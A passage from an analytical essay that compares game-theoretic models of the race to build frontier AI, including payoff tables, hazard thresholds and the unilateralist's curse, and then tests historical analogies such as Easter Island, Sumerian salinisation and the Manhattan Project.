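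He also considers players who each think their own AI is safer than their rival's. Suppose a firm puts its own chance of a safe result at 60% and its rival's at 50%. Because of that 10-point gap, the risk of a $20 billion disaster adds $2 billion to the advantage of leading, and the risk of a $200 billion disaster adds $20 billion, so a larger potential disaster speeds up the race. But if both rivals believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, and the model then relies on bias even though it is supposed to explain racing without it.

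Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters too small to threaten humanity's survival, will not slow the race, because the winner will still take nearly everything. This holds only if the disaster does not change the payoffs. Tan proposes two laws that would change them. One would require a company to post a large deposit and forfeit it if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The other would give the loser part of the prize.

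To make the firms in the example wait as long as their combined interests require, the deposit would have to be $40 billion, or the loser's share about 47%. Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still have some effect. If a limited disaster persuaded governments to pass such laws, it would slow the race in his model too.

AI development accelerated in the United States and China in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. Tan regards this as consistent with his theory. It is, but people who didn't believe the warnings would have acted the same way.

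### When two firms can hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result, although a disaster in their model also permanently ends both firms' profits. Each of two firms can see what the other is doing and can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face the same hazard, the rate at which a disaster arrives per unit of time if none has happened yet.

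Until then, a firm earns e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A gain in its own capability raises its profit at the proportional rate α, and a gain in its rival's lowers it at the rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance equally.

Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a year, the safety threshold rises by 0.5 units a year, and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Both firms start at the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. They can "race" at full speed or "pace" themselves by rising with the threshold.

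If both pace, their profits grow by 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2), or 5% a year. Subtracting this from the 15% discount rate leaves 10%, so each firm's future profits are worth 1/0.10, or 10 times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 10% a year but a disaster may end them at any moment, so they are worth 1/(0.05 + hazard) times current annual profit.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What can be an equilibrium |
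|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Only racing |
| 0.10 | 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Both racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 18% | 4.0 | 10 | Only pacing |

If both firms act alike, racing is worth more to them when the hazard is below 0.05, and pacing is worth more when it is above. In the constant-hazard case, Fudenberg and Koh find that 0.05 is also the lowest hazard at which pacing can be an equilibrium, but racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.15.

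The gap between 0.05 and 0.15 comes from the rival's response. If a leading firm slows to the pace of the threshold while its rival keeps racing, it gives up 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percentage points of profit growth a year. It will do that only to avoid a hazard above 0.15. If the rival also slows down, its progress hurts the firm less, and the firm regains 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 points, so each firm loses only 5 points overall.

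Below 0.05, both firms would lose by agreeing to pace, so competition isn't really the problem. They race because the expected loss of their own profits is small. Fudenberg and Koh count no other damage from a disaster, so the public could face an unacceptable danger that both firms accept, as with the fish farms whose waste harmed only the village downstream.

When the hazard is between 0.05 and 0.15, the firms are in a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.10, ten years of racing would bring a 63% chance of disaster, and both firms would prefer to pace. The threat of a renewed race can sustain an agreement in this range, since a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same.

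Above 0.15, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium, so shared danger can deter firms from racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can reduce the danger by slowing down, because the hazard depends on how far the leader is above the threshold. In Tan's model, the follower can't affect the danger because the leader has already deployed.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because the firms have less growth to give up. If the threshold rose by 0.8 units a year instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06. But if safety research has fallen too far behind, the firms do better by continuing to race. Existing systems above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so the firms would still face the hazard, and give up growth, while they waited for safety to catch up. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to sustain if it starts early.

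Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. In another version of the model, a firm's new systems stay secret for a fixed time before it deploys them. A firm that breaks an agreement can then build up a lead before its rival finds out, and keep much of it even if the rival races in response. In the example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can be sustained with a delay of up to about one year at a hazard of 0.06, nearly six years at 0.10, and any length above 0.15. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work.

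The benefit of transparency here seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowledge of rivals raises the risk. In their model firms choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close behind only gives a firm a reason to cut safety. Information about rivals has another use in a long race, because firms can detect cheating and respond to it, which leaves each with less to gain by cheating. AI development is closer to the long race, since companies release systems repeatedly, unless they expect one final breakthrough.

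The hidden-capabilities version also assumes that a secret system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its firm deploys it. If a system could cause a disaster while still inside the company, secrecy would be more dangerous than the model implies.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

Most of these models show that competition can cause a race but don't estimate how much of the speed comes from competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) tries to quantify this. The paper is a preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, though he says he checked all of its output. He describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario and doesn't claim to estimate the real danger.

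The scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. They race for two reasons beyond ordinary impatience. The first is the "contest", the competition for a commercial prize, in which a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The second is the "hazard externality", the part of the added danger that a company ignores because it falls on its rivals. With three equal companies, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

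In Gan's model, racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. The 69 months is a result of the model, but Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Gan then removes each cause in turn. The "hurdle" in the table is the smallest reduction in total hazard, in percentage points, for which a company will accept a month's delay.

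| What drives the companies, besides impatience | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and the hazard externality | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Only the contest | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Only the hazard externality | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap in risk depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the whole reduction. If he removes the hazard externality first, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The two causes multiply each other, because a company that counts a third of the danger behaves as though every gain from speed were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the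 chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

Gan, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, finds that more competitors make catastrophe more likely. The chance is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. He is less hopeful about one company slowing down alone. If one of the three adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. For similar reasons, he expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which doesn't limit speed.

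Gan's attribution depends on a racing speed that he chose in advance. He assumes that companies spend half their computing power on capability. At that speed, a month's delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 points, so he has to explain why companies don't delay. Impatience and the hazard externality together explain 0.75 points, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that it explains the remaining 7.5. He acknowledges that his starting assumptions largely fix this figure. But the model has no term for companies that underestimate the danger, so it would attribute any speed caused by such optimism to the contest.

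Companies that underestimate the danger could greatly undervalue delay. In Gan's model, the safety value of a month's delay at a given research share is proportional to the total hazard. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 75%, but the companies believe it is 25%. They would value a month's delay at 1.7 points instead of 8.3. The incentive from the contest would then need to be only about 1 point to keep them at the same speed. If they believed the chance was about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality would be enough without the contest.

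Beliefs that low are plausible. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of disaster at 5% to 10%, although those researchers weren't estimating the danger of this scenario and may not think like the heads of AI companies. The contest could therefore explain most of the speed he assumes or none of it.

A better test would measure the strength of the contest separately, for instance by estimating how many customers a company gains by releasing a model a month before its rivals. Gan's explanation would be much more convincing if the estimate matched the strength it requires. If a head start were worth little, optimism or some other motive would have to help explain why companies race.

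### From a possible race to the actual one

The models show that an AI company could believe exactly what it says about the danger, expect the race to leave it worse off, and still prefer taking part to watching a rival win. Continuing to build AI therefore doesn't alone prove that the company is deluded or, as people sometimes infer, that its executives don't really believe AI is dangerous.

A company's conduct in a race doesn't prove that it is rational. A company that accepts a 10% yearly hazard because its rival won't stop looks the same from outside as one that thinks the hazard is 1%, and a modeller can reproduce the behaviour of either by choosing suitable payoffs. The models also assume that each firm acts as a single decision-maker, and most assume that rivals agree on the hazard. No AI company knows the true hazard, and people within the same company disagree about it.

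The models are more useful where their predictions differ, as they do on how a rival would respond if it saw the leading company slow down. In Tan's model the rival would keep going, in Gan's it would slow down partly, and in Fudenberg and Koh's it might match the slowdown. Testing these predictions requires records of what companies did when a rival slowed down, but no one needs to know the true hazard.

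## How beliefs about danger change the race

No AI company knows the true hazard, so each has to act on an estimate. A lower estimate may make a company go faster, and it can also change which game the company is in.

### One contest, three games

Suppose two labs would each earn 50 if both held back. A lab that races alone earns 100 and leaves its rival with 20, and if both race, each can expect 50. A disaster leaves both with nothing, so each lab multiplies the racing payoffs by the chance of no disaster. The table shows one lab's payoffs under three beliefs about the danger.

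| Risk if one lab races | Risk if both race | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | Both hold back | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 90 | 18 | 40 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 70% | 40 | 8 | 15 | 50 | Stag hunt |
| 60% | 90% | 40 | 8 | 5 | 50 | Holding back is always best |

When the risks are low, racing is better for a lab whatever its rival does. The lab gets 90 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and 40 instead of 18 if the rival races. Both labs therefore race and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 by both holding back. If the risk is 60% when one lab races and 70% when both do, a lab should hold back if its rival does (50 against 40) but race if its rival races (15 against 8). If those risks are 60% and 90%, racing is worse in both cases, so each lab should hold back even without an agreement.

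The prizes are the same in every row. The labs leave the prisoner's dilemma when the risk from lone racing exceeds 50%, because mutual restraint earns a lab half of the 100 it could win by racing alone. Whether a lab should join a race that its rival has already started depends on how much danger it would add by joining. If the rival's racing alone carries a 60% risk, the lab should stay out only if joining would raise the risk above 84%. A lab that thinks it would add no danger joins however high the risk already is. Tan's firms reason this way.

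The labs act on the risks they believe in, so if they disagree, one optimist can be enough to start a race. Suppose one lab believes the risks are 10% and 20%, while the other believes they are 60% and 70%. The optimist will race whatever the other lab does. The pessimist would rather both held back, but it knows the optimist will race, so it races too.

Two pessimistic labs can also fail to hold back if they don't trust each other. At risks of 60% and 70%, a lab should hold back only if it thinks there is at least about a 40% chance that its rival will do the same.

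### Which game is the AI race?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the race is unavoidable. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps including the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. A government that believed this would fear that a delay of a few months could leave it permanently behind.

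Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that nuclear arms control in the 1980s was stable because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. He thinks a country that cheated on an AI treaty, however, could gain a decisive lead. He still takes the technology's danger seriously, and wants the United States to be about two years ahead so that it has time to spend, for example, six months on safety at a critical moment.

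He gives two reasons why a treaty would fail: the incentive to race ahead, and the fear that others will act on that incentive. Only the incentive would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Fear can also keep a race going in a stag hunt, and inspections could reduce that fear.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, replies to Aschenbrenner and to a similar argument by Hunter Ash. Ash wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building an AGI and "firing" it are the same act. He thinks deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%, because a country can't retaliate if a rival secretly builds an AGI that works safely.

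In the post's model, two sides each choose to build or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. A side that builds alone gains W if its AI is safe and loses D if it isn't, so building alone is worse than a joint pause once the chance of disaster exceeds W / (W + D). Ash's 50% threshold is correct if disaster is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The race is a stag hunt above the threshold but still a prisoner's dilemma below it, so the title overstates what the model shows.

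The harm from losing to a rival doesn't appear in this formula, as the post points out, but it does affect how much trust the two sides need. In the example with risks of 60% and 70%, suppose the loser of a one-sided race got nothing instead of 20. The game would still be a stag hunt, but a lab would have to be 60% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, instead of about 41%. Ash's fear of losing is therefore a reason to want strict verification, even if it isn't a reason to race against a rival known to be holding back.

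In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against Aschenbrenner from his own assumptions. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. An AI that could defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the few people controlling it could overthrow their own democracy. Winning alone is therefore worth little. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0.

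They also give an example in which a country races anyway. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if America doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. Building brings a 10% chance of the worst outcome and waiting brings 20%, so it builds. It would wait if inspections reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%, or if it came to think its own chance of losing control was above 20%.

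Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on inspections being possible. Governments often reject arms control because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable, since a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI work and the economy wouldn't yet depend on it. This expectation is the weakest part of their argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also oppose racing, but they note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. If so, companies are selling the same tools that a secret project would use, and an inspector might struggle to tell the project's data centre from a commercial one.

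Aschenbrenner assumes that China will race once it understands the stakes. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke a race by assuming otherwise. The evidence is mixed. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but that doesn't show that the Chinese government has decided to race. In a stag hunt, misjudging a rival's intentions can do as much damage as misjudging the technology.

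Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, calculate where one game turns into another. In their model, each of two countries either pauses or races, and a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Their formulas give these results for two evenly matched countries when the winner takes everything and racing multiplies a country's odds against a pausing rival by about 4.5:

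| How bad losing control is, compared with how good winning is | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause |

When one country has a clear lead, the other may keep racing even if the leader pauses. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike, and both consider losing control twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then pauses and the trailing country races, each regardless of what the other does. Aschenbrenner expects a country that is certain to lose to accept a deal. In this model, the trailing country would join the pause only if it thought losing control was at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. Sharing the benefits with the loser, as he proposes, would lower that figure.

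Roussel and colleagues stress that countries act on how much harm they think losing control would do, and they believe countries' estimates of that harm have been rising since 2023. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a government's estimate can also fall, or may never have been as high as its statements suggested.

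Even in research that starts from the prisoner's dilemma, the result depends on perceived danger. One example is the model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which Tan disputes. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

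These authors also mean different things by cooperation. Katzke and Futerman use the word to mean that nobody builds superintelligence. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, one country is certain to build AGI, and cooperating means building it more slowly and with more attention to risk. A government might accept one kind of cooperation and reject the other.

Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma assumes that at least some of the people in charge consider disaster unlikely or bearable. For the race to be a stag hunt, every important player must consider disaster likely enough, or bad enough, to outweigh winning. This is a strong assumption, since one confident government or company can keep the others racing.

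### The unilateralist's curse

The more players there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be too confident. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can start a project that affects everybody. Each member judges independently whether the project would do more good than harm. A harmful project goes ahead unless every member recognizes that it is harmful.

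If each of N members has a probability p of wrongly judging the project safe, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10%, that probability is 41% with five members, 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty.

The members of the group in this model all care about the common good, and they underestimate the project's value as often as they overestimate it. But the most favourable estimate decides the outcome, and in a larger group that estimate is usually further from the truth. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but Austin's multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

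A member who understands the problem can correct for it by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In one version of the model, members of a group of two do best to act only if their estimate of the project's net benefit exceeds about half the typical error in such estimates. In a group of four, it must exceed one full typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, argues that the curse is a much smaller problem for people who allow for their own fallibility. This helps only if the most confident member makes the allowance too.

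Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects to the paper's advice that people should defer more to the group, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support this advice. A group can also wrongly reject a good project, which may then get done only if somebody is willing to act alone. The objection is weaker when the possible harm is irreversible, because nobody can learn from the mistake and try again.

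The 41% may be too high for AI companies, because their errors aren't independent. The companies read the same research and hire from the same universities, so they may all be right or all be wrong. If their judgements were identical, the chance that at least one would wrongly proceed would be 10%.

But the curse is worse in a race, because rivals respond to each other, and the original model leaves this out. In a stag hunt, if one of the five actors goes ahead by mistake, the other four may follow even though they judged the danger correctly. If they always do, the 41% chance that at least one actor proceeds is also the chance that all five do.

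A mistake about a rival can start this process too. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on one, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

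### How competition selects optimists

In the unilateralist's curse, an optimist can go ahead because anyone can act alone. Frontier AI is different because building it usually takes billions of dollars and many skilled staff. Competition for that money and staff can still favour optimists.

Competition for capital, like an auction, tends to favor whoever makes the highest estimate. Suppose five companies bid for the same computing capacity, which is actually worth $10 billion to any of them. Their estimates are right on average but typically miss by $2 billion. The highest of the five estimates will be about $12.3 billion on average, and the company that made it can outbid the rest. Auction theorists call this the "winner's curse". A company may overestimate the value because it expects too many customers or too few accidents. Investors who back the founder with the most ambitious forecast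 also tend to pick someone who has overestimated.

The staff of an AI company can also end up less worried than the field as a whole without anybody changing their mind. Suppose half of all qualified researchers put the risk of disaster at 5% and half put it at 30%, so the average is 17.5%. If 80% of the less worried researchers would accept a job at a leading AI company but only 20% of the more worried ones would, the average among those who accept is 10%. When worried employees resign, the average among the remaining staff falls further.

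Not everyone who thinks a technology is dangerous stops working on it. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, reports that nearly half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by early 2025, but it also describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life at 50%. Asked why he stayed, he said that in the meantime he got to have "a nice house and car". Other worried people may join to make the technology safer, which would raise the average level of worry among the people building it.

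Bias and the structure of the race are compatible explanations to the extent that competition selects leaders who underestimate the danger. A company's leaders may sincerely hold that view and still be in charge partly because competition rewarded people who held it. Replacing them would achieve little if investors chose similar successors. Weaker competition would make room for more cautious leaders, though it wouldn't change the minds of current ones.

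### Telling bias from a response to rivals

Critics of risky projects often blame them on particular biases. To show that a bias is at work, they need evidence that would be unlikely if the company were well informed and responding rationally to its rivals.

Overconfidence means overrating one's own abilities or chances, or being surer of a judgement than one should be. A record of forecasts can reveal it. Suppose a company's engineers give each of 50 safeguards a 90% chance of surviving a month of attacks by outside testers. If only 30 survive, the engineers are overconfident, whatever their rivals are doing. If the company is racing only because of its rivals, its engineers' forecasts should be accurate, so about 45 should survive. The company may still release its system, knowing that some safeguards will fail.

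Motivated reasoning is judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants. To test for it, researchers could give a company's reviewers identical safety results, telling half that the results came from the company's own system and half that they came from a competitor's. If the first group rated the system as safer, that would be motivated reasoning. Pressure from rivals could explain why a company released a system its reviewers considered dangerous, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the reviewers rated identical results differently.

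Tracking how worried employees are before and after they join can help distinguish motivated reasoning from the selection of optimists. If selection is responsible, new employees are already less worried than the researchers who turned the job down, and stay that way. If motivated reasoning is responsible, they become less worried after they join and receive shares, without having learned anything new about the danger.

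The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term groupthink in the 1970s for what happens when members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. Comparing anonymous estimates collected before a meeting with what people say in it would help to detect groupthink. Suppose the typical private estimate of a serious accident is 20%, but nobody at the meeting mentions a figure above 5%. The group is then basing its decision on a risk that most members think is too low. In a company that was knowingly racing, somebody would mention the 20% and argue for going ahead because of a competitor. Employees may also keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, so the comparison is most informative where dissent carries no penalty.

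Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent or promised. If a new manager cancels a project that the previous one kept defending, and the rivals and prospects haven't changed, the previous manager was probably protecting a past decision. Continuing a project after its only serious rival has dropped out may also be a sign of escalation. Past spending can matter for good reasons, though, since finishing a half-built data centre costs less than building a new one.

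The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but engineers found such damage as early as 1981. The shuttle had returned safely, so after analysing the damage they judged it acceptable. After more flights with damaged seals and no disaster, they came to see it as normal. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule had become part of how they worked, so structure contributed to the bias here too.

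The timing of a change in safety standards helps to show why a company made it. If a company relaxes a limit after several harmless violations, when no competitor has done anything new, it has probably started to treat the violations as normal. If it relaxes the limit in the week of a competitor's release and records that it is accepting more risk, it is responding to the competitor. In that case, it can also be expected to restore the limit when the pressure eases, whereas a company that has come to see the looser limit as safe has no reason to do so.

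## What history shows about technologies pursued and given up

Historians have good records of what people believed when they built the atomic bomb and sold leaded petrol, but almost none for the ancient societies Wright describes. Researchers have also revised their accounts of several of those societies since his 2004 lectures.

### Hunters and large animals

Most of the world's largest land animals died out within roughly the last 50,000 years. Of the 57 species of plant-eating mammal that weighed at least a tonne, only 11 survived to the year 1000, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024). The paper concludes that people were the main cause and climate had little influence. Few small animals or plants died out, although a harsher climate should have affected them too, and the large animals disappeared from different regions at very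 different times. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) found that surviving large species also became scarcer as humans spread, and that climate explained the decline less well than human expansion did.

The evidence from North America is more disputed. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough measure of how many people and animals were alive. If hunting caused an extinction, the animals should decline as people multiply. Three cases fitted that pattern, and five fitted climate change better. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, reanalysed the same data with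 a new statistical method and found no link between human and animal numbers. Critics objected that no accurate measure of population exists for those years, and Stewart and colleagues answered them in a reply (2022).

A simulation from July 2026, *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, suggests one reason the dispute has lasted. The first people in a region are few and leave little behind, so archaeologists tend to miss their earliest sites and date their arrival too late. The animals may then seem to have declined before the hunters came, even if the hunters killed them. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models*, also from July 2026, still calls the evidence for South America inconclusive.

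Human hunters probably did cause many of these extinctions, but Wright also claims that better weapons brought plenty, then scarcity, and then the end of hunting as a way of life. Yet extinctions were mildest in Africa and southern Asia, where people and their ancestors had hunted longest. They were nearly total in Australia, where people kept hunting and gathering for tens of thousands of years afterwards. This suggests the arrival of hunters mattered more than improvements in their weapons. On Madagascar, according to the review *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar*, early hunters and foragers had little effect on the large animals, but the spread of farming and herding eventually wiped them out.

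The case is still useful as an example of harm that nobody would notice. Suppose a herd of slow-breeding animals can replace 3% of its number each year and hunters kill 4%. The herd shrinks by 1% a year, so it takes about 70 years to halve and nearly 700 to fall to a thousandth of its original size. No hunter would live to see more than a small part of the decline. If the real decline was this slow, ignorance could explain it without rivalry or self-deception.

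### Salt in Sumer

The theory that salt ruined Sumer comes mainly from *Salt and silt in ancient Mesopotamian agriculture* (Jacobsen and Adams, 1958), which argued that salt and silt contributed to the break-up of past civilisations. If a field gets a metre of river water a year, and each litre contains 0.3 grams of salt, each hectare receives three tonnes of salt. Good drainage washes it away, but southern Iraq is flat and drains badly.

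Jacobsen and Adams relied on ancient farm records. Around 3500 BC, farmers seem to have grown about as much wheat as barley, but by 2100 BC they grew hardly any wheat, which tolerates salt less well than barley. Recorded yields fell from about 2,500 litres a hectare around 2400 BC to about 900 around 1700 BC. This is a fall to roughly a third of the earlier level, the figure in Wright's book.

*Salt, Seed, and Yields in Sumerian Agriculture* (Powell, 1985) disputed the theory that salt gradually ruined Sumerian farmland, and *A Defense of the Theory of Progressive Soil Salinization* (Artzy and Hillel, 1988) replied. The yield figures come from different places and periods, so a decline in the figures may not mean that yields fell in any particular field. Farmers may also have preferred barley for reasons other than its tolerance of salt. Salt certainly damaged some land, and it remains a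 plausible reason why political power moved north, but nobody has shown that it steadily ruined the whole region.

Even if the theory is right, it doesn't explain why the Sumerians carried on. The archaeologist McGuire Gibson argued in 1974 that farmers had traditionally controlled salt by resting their fields every other year, which let wild plants dry out the subsoil. He thought rulers who wanted larger harvests made them rest the land less. If he was right, the rulers gained from a practice that harmed others, which could explain why it continued even if people knew the danger. But there is little evidence of what the rulers knew.

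### Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, is Wright's most famous case and the one that has held up worst under scrutiny. In the popular version, about 15,000 islanders cut down their forest, ran out of food and turned to war. Famine and fighting had supposedly killed 80% to 90% of them by the time Europeans arrived in 1722.

When a population collapses, later generations descend from a small number of survivors, which affects the pattern of variation in their DNA. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 Rapanui islanders probably born before the 1860s (*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, 2024). They simulated many possible population histories and compared the results with the real DNA. Histories without a collapse in the 1600s fitted best, and those in which only 10% to 50% of the islanders survived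 did not fit. The method is less able to rule out a smaller decline, and it can't measure damage to the environment.

A study of the island's gardens is weaker evidence than it first appears. Islanders spread stones on their fields to keep moisture in and add nutrients. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) trained a computer model to recognise these rock gardens in satellite images. They found only 0.76 square kilometres of them and calculated that the gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people.

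However, that calculation uses an area of 760 hectares, while 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares. Archaeology's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* gives the area as 185 acres, or about 75 hectares. With the smaller area, the same method gives a maximum of about 390 people. Early visitors estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000, so either most of the food came from somewhere else or the model missed many gardens.

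In *A new study challenges the idea* (Bower, 2024), Christopher Stevenson says the model missed rock gardens on the slopes of the largest volcano. Other archaeologists told Bower that the statue quarry had fertile soil that needed no stones. The study shows that rock gardens were rarer than earlier researchers thought, but it can't set an upper limit on the population.

Radiocarbon dates are less decisive than the DNA. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020) interprets them as showing several declines that lasted for generations. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) finds no support for a collapse, but says there are too few dates to choose between its four models. In *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction*, Stein, Curtin and colleagues accept that the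 population was stable. They found that annual rainfall fell by 600 to 800 millimetres from about 1550, which could help explain why the islanders built fewer monuments.

The islanders lost their forest, but people may not have destroyed it alone. Rats that came with the first settlers ate palm seeds. According to *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (2025), the rats could have numbered 11.2 million within 47 years and eaten enough seeds to stop the palms from regrowing. Wright emphasizes that the people who felled the last tree could see it was the last. But if rats had eaten nearly all the seeds, sparing that tree might not have saved the forest.

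The case still partly fits Wright's pattern, because clearing the land brought early gains and an irreversible loss. But the islanders adapted, and the disaster that made the case famous probably never happened. The well-documented collapse came in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took a third of the population and smallpox then reduced it to an estimated 110 people.

### The bomb after Germany dropped out

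The development of the atomic bomb is close to a clean test of what happens when a rival disappears. Britain and the United States began work on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists were far behind. The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb, should have slowed down if fear of Germany had been its only cause. It continued at full speed and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

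Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, left on Christmas Eve 1944. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would fail to build one. Even Rotblat had stayed for a time after he began to doubt that his presence was justified. In a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

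Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, and recalled their answers in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him that the project should stop, but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists there had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

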